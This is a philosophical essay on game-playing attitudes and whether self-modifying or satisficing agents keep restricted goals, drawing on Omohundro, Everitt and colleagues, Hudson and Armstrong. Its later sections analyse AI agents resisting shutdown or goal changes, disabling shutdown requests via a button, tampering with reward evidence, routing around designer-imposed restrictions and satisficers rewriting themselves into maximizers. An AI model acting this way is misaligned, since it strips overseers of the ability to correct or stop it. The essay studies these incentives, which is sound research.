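In *The opacity of play*, Nguyen (2021) accepts that such cases are common. He says he only meant to show that complete absorption for the sake of the struggle is possible, and he expects to find it more at chess tournaments than at parties. He also describes a player who "flickers". She is absorbed most of the time, but sometimes looks up, checks whether everyone is having fun, perhaps decides to spare a struggling beginner, and goes back to trying to win.

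Nguyen (2023), in *Games Unlike Life*, puts more weight on whether the desire to win extends beyond the game. Suppose he finds a strategy guide to a card game he plays with friends. If only he read it, he would be more likely to win, but the games would be duller, so he has no reason to be the only reader. He does have a reason to have everyone read it. On a game night, he can fetch a cushion for a friend's bad back while planning to ruin that friend's position on the board.

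These examples are good evidence of what Nguyen values between games. They don't break Camp's impasse, because someone who had only imagined caring about winning would also share the guide and fetch the cushion. But Camp's worry about slipping matters more to whether the preference can last. Whether the player's care about winning is real or imagined, she still values the struggle after the game, and that would bring her back to the rules. If she slips into achievement play, she will start accepting the racquetball lessons. Nguyen himself worries about a slower change outside games, which he calls value capture, in which a simple score replaces a person's richer values.

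### Inefficiency for its own sake

An agent might value choosing badly by its own standards, rather than the win or the struggle. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz considers such a desire in a short blog post, *A desire that thwarts decision theory*. He starts from the thought that decision theory shouldn't put strong limits on what people ultimately want. People may want to be rich or wise. They may also want to maximize expected utility, so presumably they may want *not* to maximize it.

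Schwarz thinks that if an agent's only basic desire is to fail to maximize expected utility, and it knows its own desires for certain, all its options must have the same expected utility. If one option had lower expected utility than another, choosing it would fail to maximize. But failing to maximize is all the agent wants, so that option would have the higher expected utility, which is a contradiction. Since its options are equal, the agent maximizes whatever it does, and its desire can never be satisfied.

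An agent that also wants other things is in a worse position. Suppose it also likes apples, but its desire not to maximize is stronger and independent of that liking. It has to choose between an apple and a banana. To put numbers on Schwarz's example, suppose the apple is worth 1, the banana is worth 0, and maximizing expected utility counts as a bad feature that subtracts 2. Either one fruit has the higher expected utility or they tie. The table shows what follows in each case.

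| Suppose this maximizes expected utility | Apple comes to | Banana comes to | So the maximizing choice is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The apple only | 1 − 2 = −1 | 0 | The banana |
| The banana only | 1 | 0 − 2 = −2 | The apple |
| Both, in a tie | 1 − 2 = −1 | 0 − 2 = −2 | The apple |

If only the apple maximizes expected utility, it has one good feature, being an apple, and a worse bad one, being the maximizing choice. The banana has neither, so the banana is better. If only the banana maximizes, the apple is better, because it is an apple and choosing it doesn't maximize. If they tie, both have the bad feature, but the apple is still better because it is an apple. Each supposition leads to a contradiction, so Schwarz concludes that at least one of the options can't have a well-defined expected utility.

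He thinks that most of his assumptions could be weaker. The agent needn't be certain of its desires, the two desires needn't be fully independent, and the desire not to maximize needn't be the stronger one. He doesn't argue for these claims in the post, but the last is easy to check. If maximizing lowers an option's value by only 0.5, the agent can consistently take the apple, which comes to 0.5 against 0 for the banana. But suppose it has to choose between two apples, worth 0.1 and 0. If only the better apple maximizes, it comes to 0.1 − 0.5, or −0.4, which is below 0. The other two suppositions fail as before. The contradiction returns whenever two options differ by less than the agent's dislike of maximizing.

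One could respond by giving up Schwarz's starting point and ruling that nobody may have this desire, or by accepting that decision theory sometimes recommends no option. A less drastic response is to narrow what the agent wants to avoid. Suppose it wants to avoid taking the best-tasting fruit, and doing so is worth 2. The apple then has a utility of 1 and the banana 0 + 2, so the agent maximizes its overall utility by taking the banana, even though the apple tastes better. This involves no contradiction, because the agent's overall utility doesn't affect which fruit tastes best.

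A golfer could have a desire of this kind about the chance that the ball ends up in the hole. Suppose the chance is 0.99 if she carries the ball in her right hand, 0.98 if she carries it in her left, and 0.6 if she uses a club. If she gets a fixed bonus for not using the surest means, she will carry the ball in her left hand. If the bonus is large enough and grows with the probability she gives up, she will look for the worst means available, and might hit the ball away from the hole. Both desires are coherent, but neither would lead her to play golf.

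Suits's player rules out certain means, such as carrying the ball in golf, and then plays as well as she can with the means that remain. Hurka and Tasioulas call this "efficiency within the rules". The rules forbid carrying the ball regardless of her expected utilities. She can therefore work out the value of each shot without first knowing which shot is best, so she avoids Schwarz's circle.

A player who loves difficulty also avoids Schwarz's problem, because a putt's difficulty depends on the green and her skill, not on whether taking it would maximize her expected utility. An agent that settles for less because of its decision rule avoids the problem too, provided it has no *desire* to fall short. The problem arises only for an agent that cares about its own maximizing as such, which players of games need not do.

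### What each would accept instead

If the golfer values difficult achievement, she should refuse an offer to fake a tournament win for her, even though she would believe she had won. Hurka appeals here to the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that could give people the pleasure of any activity by stimulating their brains. People on the machine may think they are climbing Everest, but they aren't climbing anything. Hurka thinks this is much of what is wrong with life on the machine, and the faked tournament has the same fault.

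An achievement player who only wants the prize money might accept a faked win in place of the match, if the money were real. A striving player would refuse, since she would lose the struggle. But if she played a hard match and learned a week later that the scorer had made a mistake in her favor, it shouldn't trouble her much.

Suppose she is instead offered a pill that gives her the feeling of a long, hard struggle while she lies on a sofa. This differs from Millgram's pill, which produces a desire. The lover of achievement refuses it for the same reason she refuses the machine. A striving player's answer depends on what she wants from the struggle. If she plays racquetball for her health, she has no use for the pill, because it gives her no exercise.

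Someone who plays for the experience is in a more awkward position, because a pill that produced the same experience should serve her just as well as a climb. Riggle asks whether Nguyen values harmonious action itself or only the experience of harmony between one's abilities and the task, and reads him as valuing the experience. Nguyen could reply that he means the experience of solutions the player came up with herself, and that someone who takes the pill comes up with none. But this matters only to a player who cares whether she really came up with the solutions, and such a player wants more than the experience. A climber who wanted only the feeling would turn down a helicopter ride to the summit to get it, but she would also give up climbing if a pill could provide it.

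A more ordinary case is the offer of a harder rule. The lover of difficulty should welcome it as long as she can still expect to succeed, while a striving player will accept it if it improves the struggle. Nguyen once overheard two fly fishers arguing in a fishing shop. One, a purist, used only dry flies, which float. The other was also willing to use nymphs, which sink, and argued that the goal was to catch fish and that nymphs often caught more. The purist agreed that nymphs caught more, but liked the casting, the pauses and having to hike further to find fish, and thought that sometimes catching nothing added to the drama. Nguyen told them that the purist preferred a game with more restrictions. A striving player may just as reasonably want an easier rule. Nguyen, who says he has never got beyond a middling level as a climber, looks for climbs that suit his abilities.

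If an agent always prefers more inefficiency to less, every harder rule is an improvement, and it has no reason to stop before the task becomes hopeless. A golfer with the attitude Suits describes may not want a harder rule, because she accepted the rules to make golf possible and the existing ones already do that. If the club proposed that everyone play one-handed, she could decline without being lazy, since she wants to play golf, not the hardest game that uses a ball and a hole.

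## Would a self-modifying agent keep a restriction built into its goal?

A climber may decline a helicopter because part of what she wants is to walk up. Suppose she can edit her utility function. Even though deleting the part about walking would make her goal much easier to reach, she would judge the deletion as Gandhi judges the pill, by the values she already has, and those include walking up.

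### The argument for goal preservation

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the standard argument that almost all self-improving systems will guard their utility functions against modification. A change to an agent's own software affects everything it does from then on. A change that makes the agent learn faster helps it for the rest of its existence, but one that alters its goals may make it do badly for just as long, judged by the goals it has now.

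In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk about the paper, Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books. A malicious arsonist suggests a change that would give it the goal of burning them. If the agent accepted, it would spend its future working against what it currently wants.

The argument doesn't depend on what the goal is, so it should apply to a wish to reach summits on foot as much as to a wish to collect books. Omohundro allows three exceptions. First, a utility function may refer to itself. For example, an agent that only wants its stored utility function to equal zero should change the function to zero. Second, if storing the function takes up a lot of memory, an agent may delete parts it never expects to use. Third, if other agents can inspect the function, an agent may benefit from adding a desire to take revenge even when doing so would harm it, and letting its rivals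 see that desire.

### Three ways to score a rewrite

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, formalized this argument and looked for cases where it fails. In their model, an agent acts on the world at each step and also chooses the utility function it will have at the next step. In a second version, it instead chooses its next policy, which is a rule that gives an action for every possible history. In either version, the agent can remain unmodified by choosing the utility function or policy it already has.

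Each step has a utility between 0 and 1, and the agent maximizes the expected total. Utility *k* steps from now is multiplied by γ^*k*, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, so the total can never exceed 1/(1 − γ).

An agent could work out this total in different ways, and Everitt and colleagues define three:

- A *hedonistic* value function scores each future step by the utility function the agent will have by then.
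- An *ignorant* value function scores the future by the agent's present utility function, but predicts its actions as if its present policy would go on choosing them after any rewrite.
- A *realistic* value function also scores the future by the present utility function, but predicts the actions that the rewritten agent would really take.

They prove a different result for each type of agent. It is optimal for a hedonistic agent to give itself a utility function that assigns 1 to everything, because this guarantees the maximum value of 1/(1 − γ) whatever happens afterwards. An ignorant agent is indifferent between ways of rewriting itself because it doesn't expect them to affect its actions, so it may damage itself by accident. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally by its original utility function.

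The proof for the realistic agent goes one step at a time. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and is considering a new policy that would do worse after some observation. The agent assigns every observation a probability above zero, so adopting it would lower the agent's expected utility. An agent that acts optimally therefore won't adopt the policy, and the same reasoning applies at the next step.

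"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" gives the example of an agent that plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it permanently set its own utility to 1. A hedonistic agent uses the bug, but a realistic agent doesn't, because it predicts that its modified self would have no reason to play well.

### The climber's rewrite

The model allows goals like the climber's, since its utility functions are defined over histories of actions and observations. Suppose a summit reached on foot is worth 10 to her and one reached by helicopter is worth 1. She succeeds with probability 0.6 on foot and 0.99 by air. Walking has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 = 6 and flying has 0.99 × 1 = 0.99, so she walks. Someone then offers to rewrite her utility function so that any summit is worth 10. Her successor would fly, because flying would then have an expected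 utility of 0.99 × 10 = 9.9.

| How she scores the offer | Keeping the restriction | Removing it | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic: by her present values, expecting her successor to fly | 6 | 0.99 | Refuses |
| Ignorant: by her present values, expecting to go on walking | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Hedonistic: by her successor's values | 6 | 9.9 | Accepts |

The realistic climber refuses because the rewrite would leave her with about five fewer units of what she now cares about. It doesn't matter to her that her successor would be more successful and just as pleased. The hedonistic climber accepts, but she would prefer a rewrite that made sitting in her tent worth 10. That would score 10, compared with 9.9 for becoming an efficient mountaineer, and she would no longer need to climb.

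Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had already proved that an agent with a realistic value function would not change its utility function. He assumed that the agent modifies itself only when that is strictly better, so it stays as it is when there is a tie. Everitt and colleagues point out that without this assumption, Hibbard's result shows only that one of the agent's best policies is not to modify itself, which is true even of an ignorant agent. They drop the assumption and show that however a realistic agent breaks ties, its modifications are harmless by its original values.

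### Does she have to use her present values?

Everitt and colleagues admit that the good performance of realistic agents is "nearly tautological", since they define these agents as maximizing their original utility. The argument therefore depends mostly on whether an agent actually evaluates its future by its present values.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. They say that instrumental rationality only requires the agent to take suitable means to the goals it currently has. An agent that abandons a goal and then doesn't achieve it has not failed at anything it was still trying to do.

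A critic in a LessWrong discussion of the paper adapts one of its examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button. If she ignores the button, she paints on the first day and stops on the second, when she no longer wants a blue wall. The critic thinks she goes wrong when she decides not to press it, because she still wants the wall to be blue at that point and must keep the goal to get it painted.

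The critic is right about a Marian who wants the wall to end up blue. In the same discussion, one of the paper's authors answers that they are only denying that it would be irrational to drop the goal, not predicting what an agent will do. The question about the climber, though, is what she will do. If she now values a future in which she has walked to the summit, she will refuse the rewrite, whether or not reason requires her to.

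Some goals do work as Southan and colleagues describe. Nguyen's striving player wants to collect green tokens during the game and loses nothing by ceasing to want them afterwards. The theorem about realistic agents doesn't show that the player would keep this goal, because he doesn't use it to evaluate the time after the game. The theorem applies to the climber's goal only if having walked matters to her beyond the time when she is trying to do it.

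Goals may also differ in how strongly they favor their own preservation. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), the philosopher Gallow argues that randomly chosen desires would bias an agent towards preserving them but wouldn't guarantee that it did.

### What the theorem assumes

Everitt and colleagues make several assumptions that a real climber, or a real machine, might not meet:

- The agent is a perfect maximizer.
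- It knows what each rewrite would do to its later behavior.
- It can make any rewrite at any time.
- Its utility function neither rewards nor punishes rewriting as such.
- Its observations don't depend on its rewrites, except through what it goes on to do.

They also guarantee good behavior only in situations that the agent gets into. The agent might adopt a policy under which it would behave badly in a situation that its own choices prevent.

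The third assumption overstates what most agents can do, but this makes the result stronger. If a climber keeps her values when she could make any rewrite, she will also keep them when she has fewer to choose from.

The first assumption matters much more. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) considers agents whose choices are slightly worse than the best available. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9, so that an agent can gain at most 10 in total, and its choices may fall short of the best by up to 0.01. A rewrite that would ruin everything from some distant step onwards can reduce the discounted total by less than 0.01 today. The agent may therefore accept it, and will already have changed by the time the loss is close enough to look large.

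In the worst case, the loss from step *t* onwards is 0.01/0.9^(*t* − 1), up to the maximum of 10. It is about 0.1 at step 23 and reaches 10 by step 67. Other kinds of error don't build up like this. If an agent maximizes perfectly but its utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 at each step, it loses at most 0.2, however long it runs.

Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every imperfect agent would do so badly. But a slightly careless climber could keep her restriction for next summer's climb while accepting a rewrite that removes it for climbs decades from now.

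An agent may also find it hard to predict what a rewrite would do. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) proves that if a rewriting procedure preserves a property in some programs and destroys it in others, no algorithm can determine in every case whether the property would survive the next rewrite.

An agent can still prove that particular rewrites are safe. The Gödel machine, a design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, makes only changes it has proved beneficial. A climber this cautious would keep her restriction, but she might have to reject a harmless improvement to her route-planning because she couldn't prove it was harmless.

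The last assumption rules out Omohundro's case of agents that inspect one another. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) gives a friendlier example, in which an agent changes its goals to always honor contracts, because others will then be more willing to deal with it. Hibbard excludes such cases too, by assuming that the environment can't read the agent's program.

If other people can read the climber's values, she may have a reason to tighten or loosen her restriction. Suppose a park admits only climbers who would never fly to a summit. Our climber would fly if her chance on foot were bad enough, so the park turns her away. She would tighten her restriction by rewriting her values to make flying worthless to her, because she could then enter and expect 6 instead of 0. A helicopter company that trained only people who didn't mind flying could give her a reason to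 loosen the restriction.

### Stable values without restricted conduct

Now suppose a summit reached by helicopter is worth 7 to the climber instead of 1. A summit on foot is still worth 10, so she would walk if both ways were equally likely to succeed. But flying now has an expected utility of 0.99 × 7 = 6.93, against 6 for walking, so she flies.

The climber hasn't rewritten anything, and her preference for walking is as stable as before. The theorem preserves her whole utility function, including how much of her chance of success she is willing to give up to walk. She may still fly on every trip if walking would always lower that chance by more than she is willing to accept.

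It also means she will resist becoming stricter. Suppose someone offered to turn her into a purist who gave a helicopter summit no value, and nobody else could see the difference. As a purist she would walk, which is worth 6 by her present values. Flying is worth 6.93, so she would refuse the offer.

On this one trip, she loses nothing by making the original rewrite, which makes every summit worth 10. She and her successor would both fly, so both earn 6.93 by her present values. Everitt and colleagues allow a realistic agent to make such a rewrite because it does no harm.

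The restriction is worth keeping only if it might make a difference later. Suppose that in good weather her chance of succeeding on foot rises to 0.8. She would then walk, for an expected utility of 8, while her successor would still fly, for only 6.93 by her present values. If she expects any such days, she refuses the rewrite. If she is sure there will never be one, Omohundro's exception about storage applies, and she could delete her preference for walking to save space without any visible change in her behavior.

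### The price of maximizing

A realistic climber who keeps her restriction is still a maximizer. Her goal rules out flying, or makes it less attractive, but it doesn't limit how hard she tries to get up on foot. Each percentage point added to her chance of succeeding on foot is worth 0.1 to her. If her utility function includes nothing else, she will do almost anything to raise that chance, such as emptying a rescue hut of its supplies or bolting a staircase to the mountain.

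Omohundro makes the same point about a robot that only wants to play chess. He expects it to resist being switched off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources. None of this breaks a rule of chess. The rules of games don't forbid such acts because human players usually have other values that hold them back.

Her extremism is also as stable as her restriction. If a rewrite would make her more considerate but lower her chance of succeeding on foot from 0.6 to 0.5, she would refuse it, because it would score 5 and staying as she is would score 6.

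The climber would keep a gap in her goal for the same reason that she refused to give up walking. Suppose her utility function counts a climb as "on foot" if she walks the last hundred meters. She can then fly to just below the top and walk from there, which is worth 9.9 if it succeeds with probability 0.99. If someone points out the gap and offers to close it, she refuses, because by her present values a successor who walked the whole way would earn only 6.

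This gap is a more serious problem for an artificial agent whose designer wrote the description than for human climbers, who mostly know what they mean by "on foot". The agent maximizes what the designer wrote, even where the designer meant something else. Omohundro considers a system whose designers try to prevent self-improvement by giving it a revulsion to changing its own code. He thinks the system would look for ways around the revulsion. It might run an interpreted layer on top of its code and change only that layer, or build another agent to do the computations it couldn't do itself.

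*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) uses a simple grid world to show how fixing one unwanted behavior can cause another. An agent wants to reach a target, but its path crosses a tile that may trigger a request to shut down. A button elsewhere disables these requests. By default, the agent goes straight to the target and refuses any request. If its designers forbid refusal, it makes a detour to press the button. If they instead reward it for accepting requests, it goes back to trigger more of them.

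The designers could forbid the button too, but Hudson notes that in more complicated settings nobody can list every way of preventing a request, so he recommends removing the incentive for all such actions. A restriction on climbing can also be broad or narrow. A climber who values only "not using a helicopter" might take a balloon. If she instead values gaining every meter of height with her own legs, she has no reason to use a balloon, a cable car or anything else that might carry her up.

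An agent may also tamper with its evidence. Everitt and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't rule out the chess agent altering the chessboard program so that it reports wins. Similarly, if the climber's utility depended only on what a step counter and an altimeter showed, she could fake the readings in her tent by shaking the counter and heating the altimeter, without editing her values.

Hibbard's remedy is to define utility by what the agent's model of the world implies is really happening. In his two examples, the agent needs accurate observations to score well, so it has a reason not to corrupt them. He doesn't prove this for agents in general.

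### Goals that favor their own revision

So far, the climber's goal has given her a reason to resist being changed. Hudson shows how to turn nearly any goal into a *corrigible* one, which gives an agent no incentive to avoid changes that arrive through an approved channel. To apply this to the climber, suppose there is a 50% chance that her coach will radio during the climb and ask her to accept the rewrite that makes every summit worth 10. As in the first case, a helicopter summit is worth 1 to her now. She could refuse the request without penalty, or take a longer path out of radio range, which would lower her expected utility from 6 to 5.5.

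Under her original goal, taking the direct path and refusing is worth 6. Taking the direct path and accepting is worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 0.99, or about 3.5. She therefore refuses, and if she couldn't refuse, she would take the longer path.

Hudson's method gives her a new goal. The new goal scores each path by its value under the original goal if she refused all requests, plus a small bonus, say 0.1, for accepting them. The direct path with acceptance now scores 6.1 and the longer one scores 5.6. She also cares only about the score of her present choice, so she has no reason to protect her goal for the sake of later choices. She takes the direct path, keeps her radio on, and does as the coach asks.

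Until the coach calls, this climber still turns down helicopters. Hudson's method also gives her no incentive to rewrite herself, so her preference for walking can last as long as the coach allows. But the method is meant for agents that don't value having a particular goal for its own sake, and some climbers might. A climber who wants to go on being the sort of person who walks up mountains has a reason to resist the coach that the method doesn't remove.

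People may also revise their goals as they learn, without anyone asking them to. Someone may take up climbing for the views and later discover that she cares about getting up on foot. Everitt and colleagues warn that if an agent learns its values by changing its utility function, a realistic agent will have an incentive to turn itself into one that doesn't learn. A beginner who evaluated changes to her goals as a realistic agent does would keep the goal she had on her first day.

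Hibbard describes a proposal by Daniel Dewey that avoids this problem. The agent has several possible utility functions, assigns each a probability, and updates those probabilities as it observes more. The way it learns is then part of its goal, so it has no reason to stop learning.

Suppose the climber thinks it 70% likely that reaching the summit by helicopter is worth 1 to her, and 30% likely that it is worth 10, the same as reaching it on foot. Flying then has an expected utility of 0.99 × (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 10), or about 3.7, while walking has an expected utility of 6, so she walks. If experience lowered the 70% to below about 44%, she would start flying. She would have no reason to prevent this in advance, because she wants to act on whichever description of her values turns out to be right.

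## Would an agent that settles for good enough stay that way?

Suppose the climber's restriction is in her decision rule instead, and she accepts the first plan that gives her at least an even chance of reaching the summit. She considers walking first, estimates a 0.6 chance of success, and sets off. Flying would have given her a 0.99 chance. The argument for goal preservation doesn't apply to this rule, because the rule isn't part of her goal. Following it lowers her chance of getting what she values by 39 percentage points.

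A *satisficer* is an agent that accepts any option whose expected utility reaches a set threshold. Researchers hoped such agents would pursue goals mildly, but then began to doubt that they would remain satisficers if they could rewrite themselves.

### A cap and a threshold

People use the word "satisficer" for two designs, and one of them, an agent with capped utility, is still a maximizer. Arbital's *Mild optimization* gives the example of a machine built to paint a car pink. Its utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so a second pink car adds nothing. But the machine can never be certain that the first car is pink, and it ranks a 0.9999 chance above a 0.999 chance. If a little more energy always improves that chance slightly, the machine will use all the energy it can reach, even though its utility is capped.

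The other design puts the threshold on expected utility. If the threshold is 0.95, the machine may paint the car, glance at it and stop. It may also pursue a 0.99999999 chance that the car is painted, since that is above 0.95 too.

Stuart Armstrong uses the word in the second sense in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). His example is an agent that gets one unit of utility per paperclip and has a threshold of 9. It is content once it is 90% sure it has made ten paperclips, because 0.9 × 10 = 9.

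A reader of the post pointed out that the two designs treat gambles differently. Suppose a gamble has a one in 10^100 chance of producing 10^101 paperclips and otherwise produces none. The expected number is 10, so Armstrong's satisficer may take the gamble. An agent whose utility stops rising at nine paperclips values the prize no more than nine paperclips, so it finds the gamble almost worthless and would rather make nine for certain. A threshold on expected utility therefore doesn't make an agent cautious.

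### Why a satisficer might rewrite itself

Armstrong argues that a satisficer which can improve itself has an easy way to reach its threshold, which is to become a maximizer. In steps, the argument is this:

1. A maximizer always takes the option with the highest expected utility, and a satisficer sometimes takes a lower one.
2. So E(U | the agent becomes a maximizer) ≥ E(U | the agent remains a satisficer), where E(U) is expected utility. Armstrong allows an exception for cases where others punish maximizers.
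3. So if the satisficer has a plan that reaches its threshold, becoming a maximizer and leaving the job to its new self reaches the threshold too.
4. For an agent that can easily edit itself, the rewrite may be simpler than the plan.
5. So it will choose the rewrite.

The first three steps show that the agent *may* rewrite itself. The climber's threshold is 0.5, walking gives her 0.6, and becoming a maximizer gives her 0.99, because she would then fly. Both options meet the threshold, and her rule doesn't favor either. The argument shows that she *will* rewrite herself only if she also prefers whatever is simpler, and a threshold contains no such preference. If she considers familiar plans before strange ones, she will walk.

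Some readers asked Armstrong why a satisficer wouldn't be satisfied to remain one. He answered that becoming a maximizer would meet the threshold, whereas remaining a satisficer might not. If remaining one always met it, the agent would be content to stay as it was forever and never get anything done. His reply is fair for an agent that has no plan yet, but the climber already has a plan worth 0.6.

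Armstrong made a more modest claim in *Agents that don't become maximisers* (2017). If one policy has a higher expected utility than another, a maximizer must choose it over the other, and a satisficer is allowed to. A satisficer may therefore always act like a maximizer, but a maximizer can't settle for a good enough policy when a better one is available.

### How the agent breaks ties

A satisficer's behavior depends heavily on how it picks among the options that are good enough. Suppose the climber picks at random each morning from all the plans above her threshold, and one in a hundred of those plans includes becoming a maximizer. The chance that she is still a satisficer is 0.99^100, or about 37%, after a hundred mornings, and less than 3% after a year, so given enough mornings she is almost certain to become a maximizer. Once she does, she will refuse to change back if that would make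 her summits less likely.

Choosing at random also favors whatever kind of option is most common. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates this with the video game Pac-Man, in which the player can go left and be killed by a ghost, or go right and live to reach either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these three endings. A maximizer survives in four of them because two of the three endings require it to be alive.

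If Pac-Man has a threshold of 3 and chooses at random among the endings that pass, it always survives in the two assignments where death is worth 0. In the other four, death and one of the fruits both pass, so it survives half the time. Its average chance of survival is 2/3, the same as the maximizer's. Turner and Tadepalli prove that many decision procedures tend to favor options that keep more possibilities open, which they call seeking power. Their result concerns most ways of assigning utilities, so it doesn't predict what any one agent will do. But it does mean that lowering a threshold and choosing at random among the options that pass won't necessarily make an agent modest.

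The climber would stay as she is if she broke ties as Hibbard's agent does, in favor of not modifying herself. For a satisficer, two plans that meet the threshold are equally good, so she would walk and turn down the rewrite. She would also turn down an offer to change the tie-breaking rule, as long as she could reach her threshold without it. Her stability would come from a bias in favor of staying the same, which her designer would have to build in alongside the threshold.

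### The game show

Even that bias fails if the agent can't reach its threshold while it remains a satisficer. BruceyB, a reader of Armstrong's 2011 post, described such a case. Sally the Satisficer wants paperclips, has a threshold of 9, and is about to appear on a game show whose rules she knows. The host will toss a coin. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down, she gets 10.

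If she wins as a satisficer, she will accept the first prize, because 9 is good enough. Her expected number of paperclips is therefore 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 9 = 8.5, which is below her threshold. If she rewrites herself as a maximizer before the toss, she will hold out for the second prize, and her expected number is 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 10 = 9. This meets her threshold, so she rewrites herself.

This case assumes that Sally takes the first prize that is good enough, but not that she prefers the simpler course. Her threshold would also allow her to refuse 9 and take 10. If she would refuse 9 with probability *p*, her expected number is 8.5 + *p*/2, which reaches 9 only when *p* is 1. She therefore fails her own test unless she is certain to turn down a prize she finds acceptable.

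She doesn't have to become a maximizer, though. She could raise her threshold to 10 for the length of the show, or ask the host beforehand to skip the first prize, much as Ulysses asked his crew to tie him up. Either would bring her expected number to 9. BruceyB's case therefore proves only that a satisficer may have to change something about its later choices.

If Sally's threshold were 9.5, even a maximizer would fall short, and a rule that accepts whatever reaches the threshold would not help her choose. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) examines a similar case, in which a learning program tries out options and compares their average rewards with a fixed satisfaction level. If none reaches that level, the program rates every option as unsatisfactory and keeps exploring without settling on one, so an unreachable threshold does not make an agent mild.

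### Choosing a whole policy in advance

Sally gets into trouble because she makes one choice at a time. Before the toss she would like to refuse the 9 paperclips, but after winning she will find them good enough. Suppose she instead chooses a complete policy before the show and then carries it out. A policy of accepting the first prize has an expected value of 8.5, and a policy of refusing it has an expected value of 9. Only the second is good enough, so she adopts it, and if she wins she turns down the 9 paperclips without needing to rewrite herself.

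Decision theorists call an agent *updateless* if it always follows the policy it would have chosen before it learned anything. When a reader raised this possibility, Armstrong agreed that an updateless satisficer wouldn't need the rewrite, but said it would often behave like a maximizer anyway.

An updateless satisficer has to maximize only when no other policy meets its threshold. That happens in the game show, where only the best policy reaches 9. If Sally's threshold were 8.5, both policies would pass, and she could take her 9 paperclips and leave. Armstrong still worried that an updateless satisficer that couldn't work out every policy in advance might turn itself into a maximizer as a precaution. Demski and colleagues sketch results on when updateless agents keep their properties, but the agents they consider maximize expected utility, so we can't use those results to predict what Sally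 would do.

### Is satisficing reflectively consistent?

According to Arbital's *Reflective stability*, a satisficer is reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable. It will approve of building another satisficer, but it may also approve of building a maximizer. Armstrong (2017) says in *Not all non-maximisers become maximisers* that satisficers aren't even reflectively consistent, because they sometimes prefer to become maximizers.

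They disagree because Arbital assumes that a satisfactory successor will produce satisfactory results. This is usually true, and when it is, the agent can approve the successor. Sally's successor would make a satisfactory choice after winning, but Sally has to judge it before the toss, when the coin might still land the other way. The answer therefore depends on whether the agent applies its threshold to single choices or to whole policies.

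| Agent | Would it approve a successor like itself? | Would it approve a maximizer with no cap? |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizes a capped utility | Yes | Not if the maximizer would take gambles that lower the chance of reaching the cap |
| Applies a threshold to one choice at a time | Only if its later choices would reach the threshold on average | Yes, if any policy reaches the threshold |
| Applies a threshold to whole policies | Yes, if any policy reaches the threshold | Yes, if any policy reaches the threshold |

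Armstrong is right about the second agent and Arbital is right about the third. Neither agent is reflectively stable. A bias towards staying the same can stop them from choosing the maximizer, but their thresholds would still allow that choice.

### An upper bound as well

A satisficer can approve a maximizer because it sets no upper limit on expected utility. Armstrong therefore considers an agent that accepts a policy only if the policy's expected utility lies between a lower and an upper bound. This agent generally won't turn itself into a maximizer, because a maximizer might exceed the upper bound.

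He illustrates this with an agent that will see two payoffs, each drawn at random from 0 to 1 with every value equally likely, and must take one of them. If it always takes the larger, it can expect 2/3. If it chooses at random, it can expect 1/2. It could also take the larger when both exceed 1/2, and otherwise choose at random. There are three cases to add up for this mixed policy:

- Both payoffs exceed 1/2 with probability 1/4, and the larger one then averages 5/6.
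- Exactly one exceeds 1/2 with probability 1/2, and a random choice then averages 1/2.
- Neither exceeds 1/2 with probability 1/4, and a random choice then averages 1/4.

The mixed policy's expected payoff is 1/4 × 5/6 + 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 25/48, or about 0.52. If the agent's bounds are 0.51 and 0.53, this policy falls within them, while always taking the larger payoff scores too high and choosing at random scores too low. Armstrong says that no natural utility function is maximized by this policy. But if the bounds lie just on either side of 2/3, the maximizer's expected payoff, the agent has to do nearly as well as a maximizer. It may also simply maximize, because the upper bound rules that out only when the best policy's expected payoff is above it.

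With both a lower and an upper bound, the climber would turn down the helicopter even if it were the first plan she thought of. Suppose she accepts only plans that give her between a 0.5 and a 0.7 chance of reaching the summit. Walking passes at 0.6, and flying fails at 0.99 because it is too reliable. She rejects flying only because of the odds, so although she seems to prefer climbing on foot, she would also accept a plan that involves no walking. She could roll a ten-sided die, fly if it showed six or less, and otherwise stay at home, which would give her an acceptable chance of 0.6 × 0.99, or about 0.59.

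Armstrong recognizes this weakness. The agent can follow an extreme policy as long as it mixes in some deliberate inefficiency, and he conceded in reply to a reader that the design "isn't really any better" than an ordinary satisficer.

An agent like this may also avoid information. If the climber heard a perfect forecast of how her walk would end, her chance would become 0 or 1. Both are outside her bounds, so she might prefer not to hear the forecast. If she could rewrite herself first, she could avoid this problem by becoming someone who ignores it. Armstrong found a similar problem in 2011, when he considered forbidding a satisficer to let its expected utility ever fall below the threshold. He concluded that once it reached the threshold, it would blind itself or turn itself off so that no bad news could reach it.

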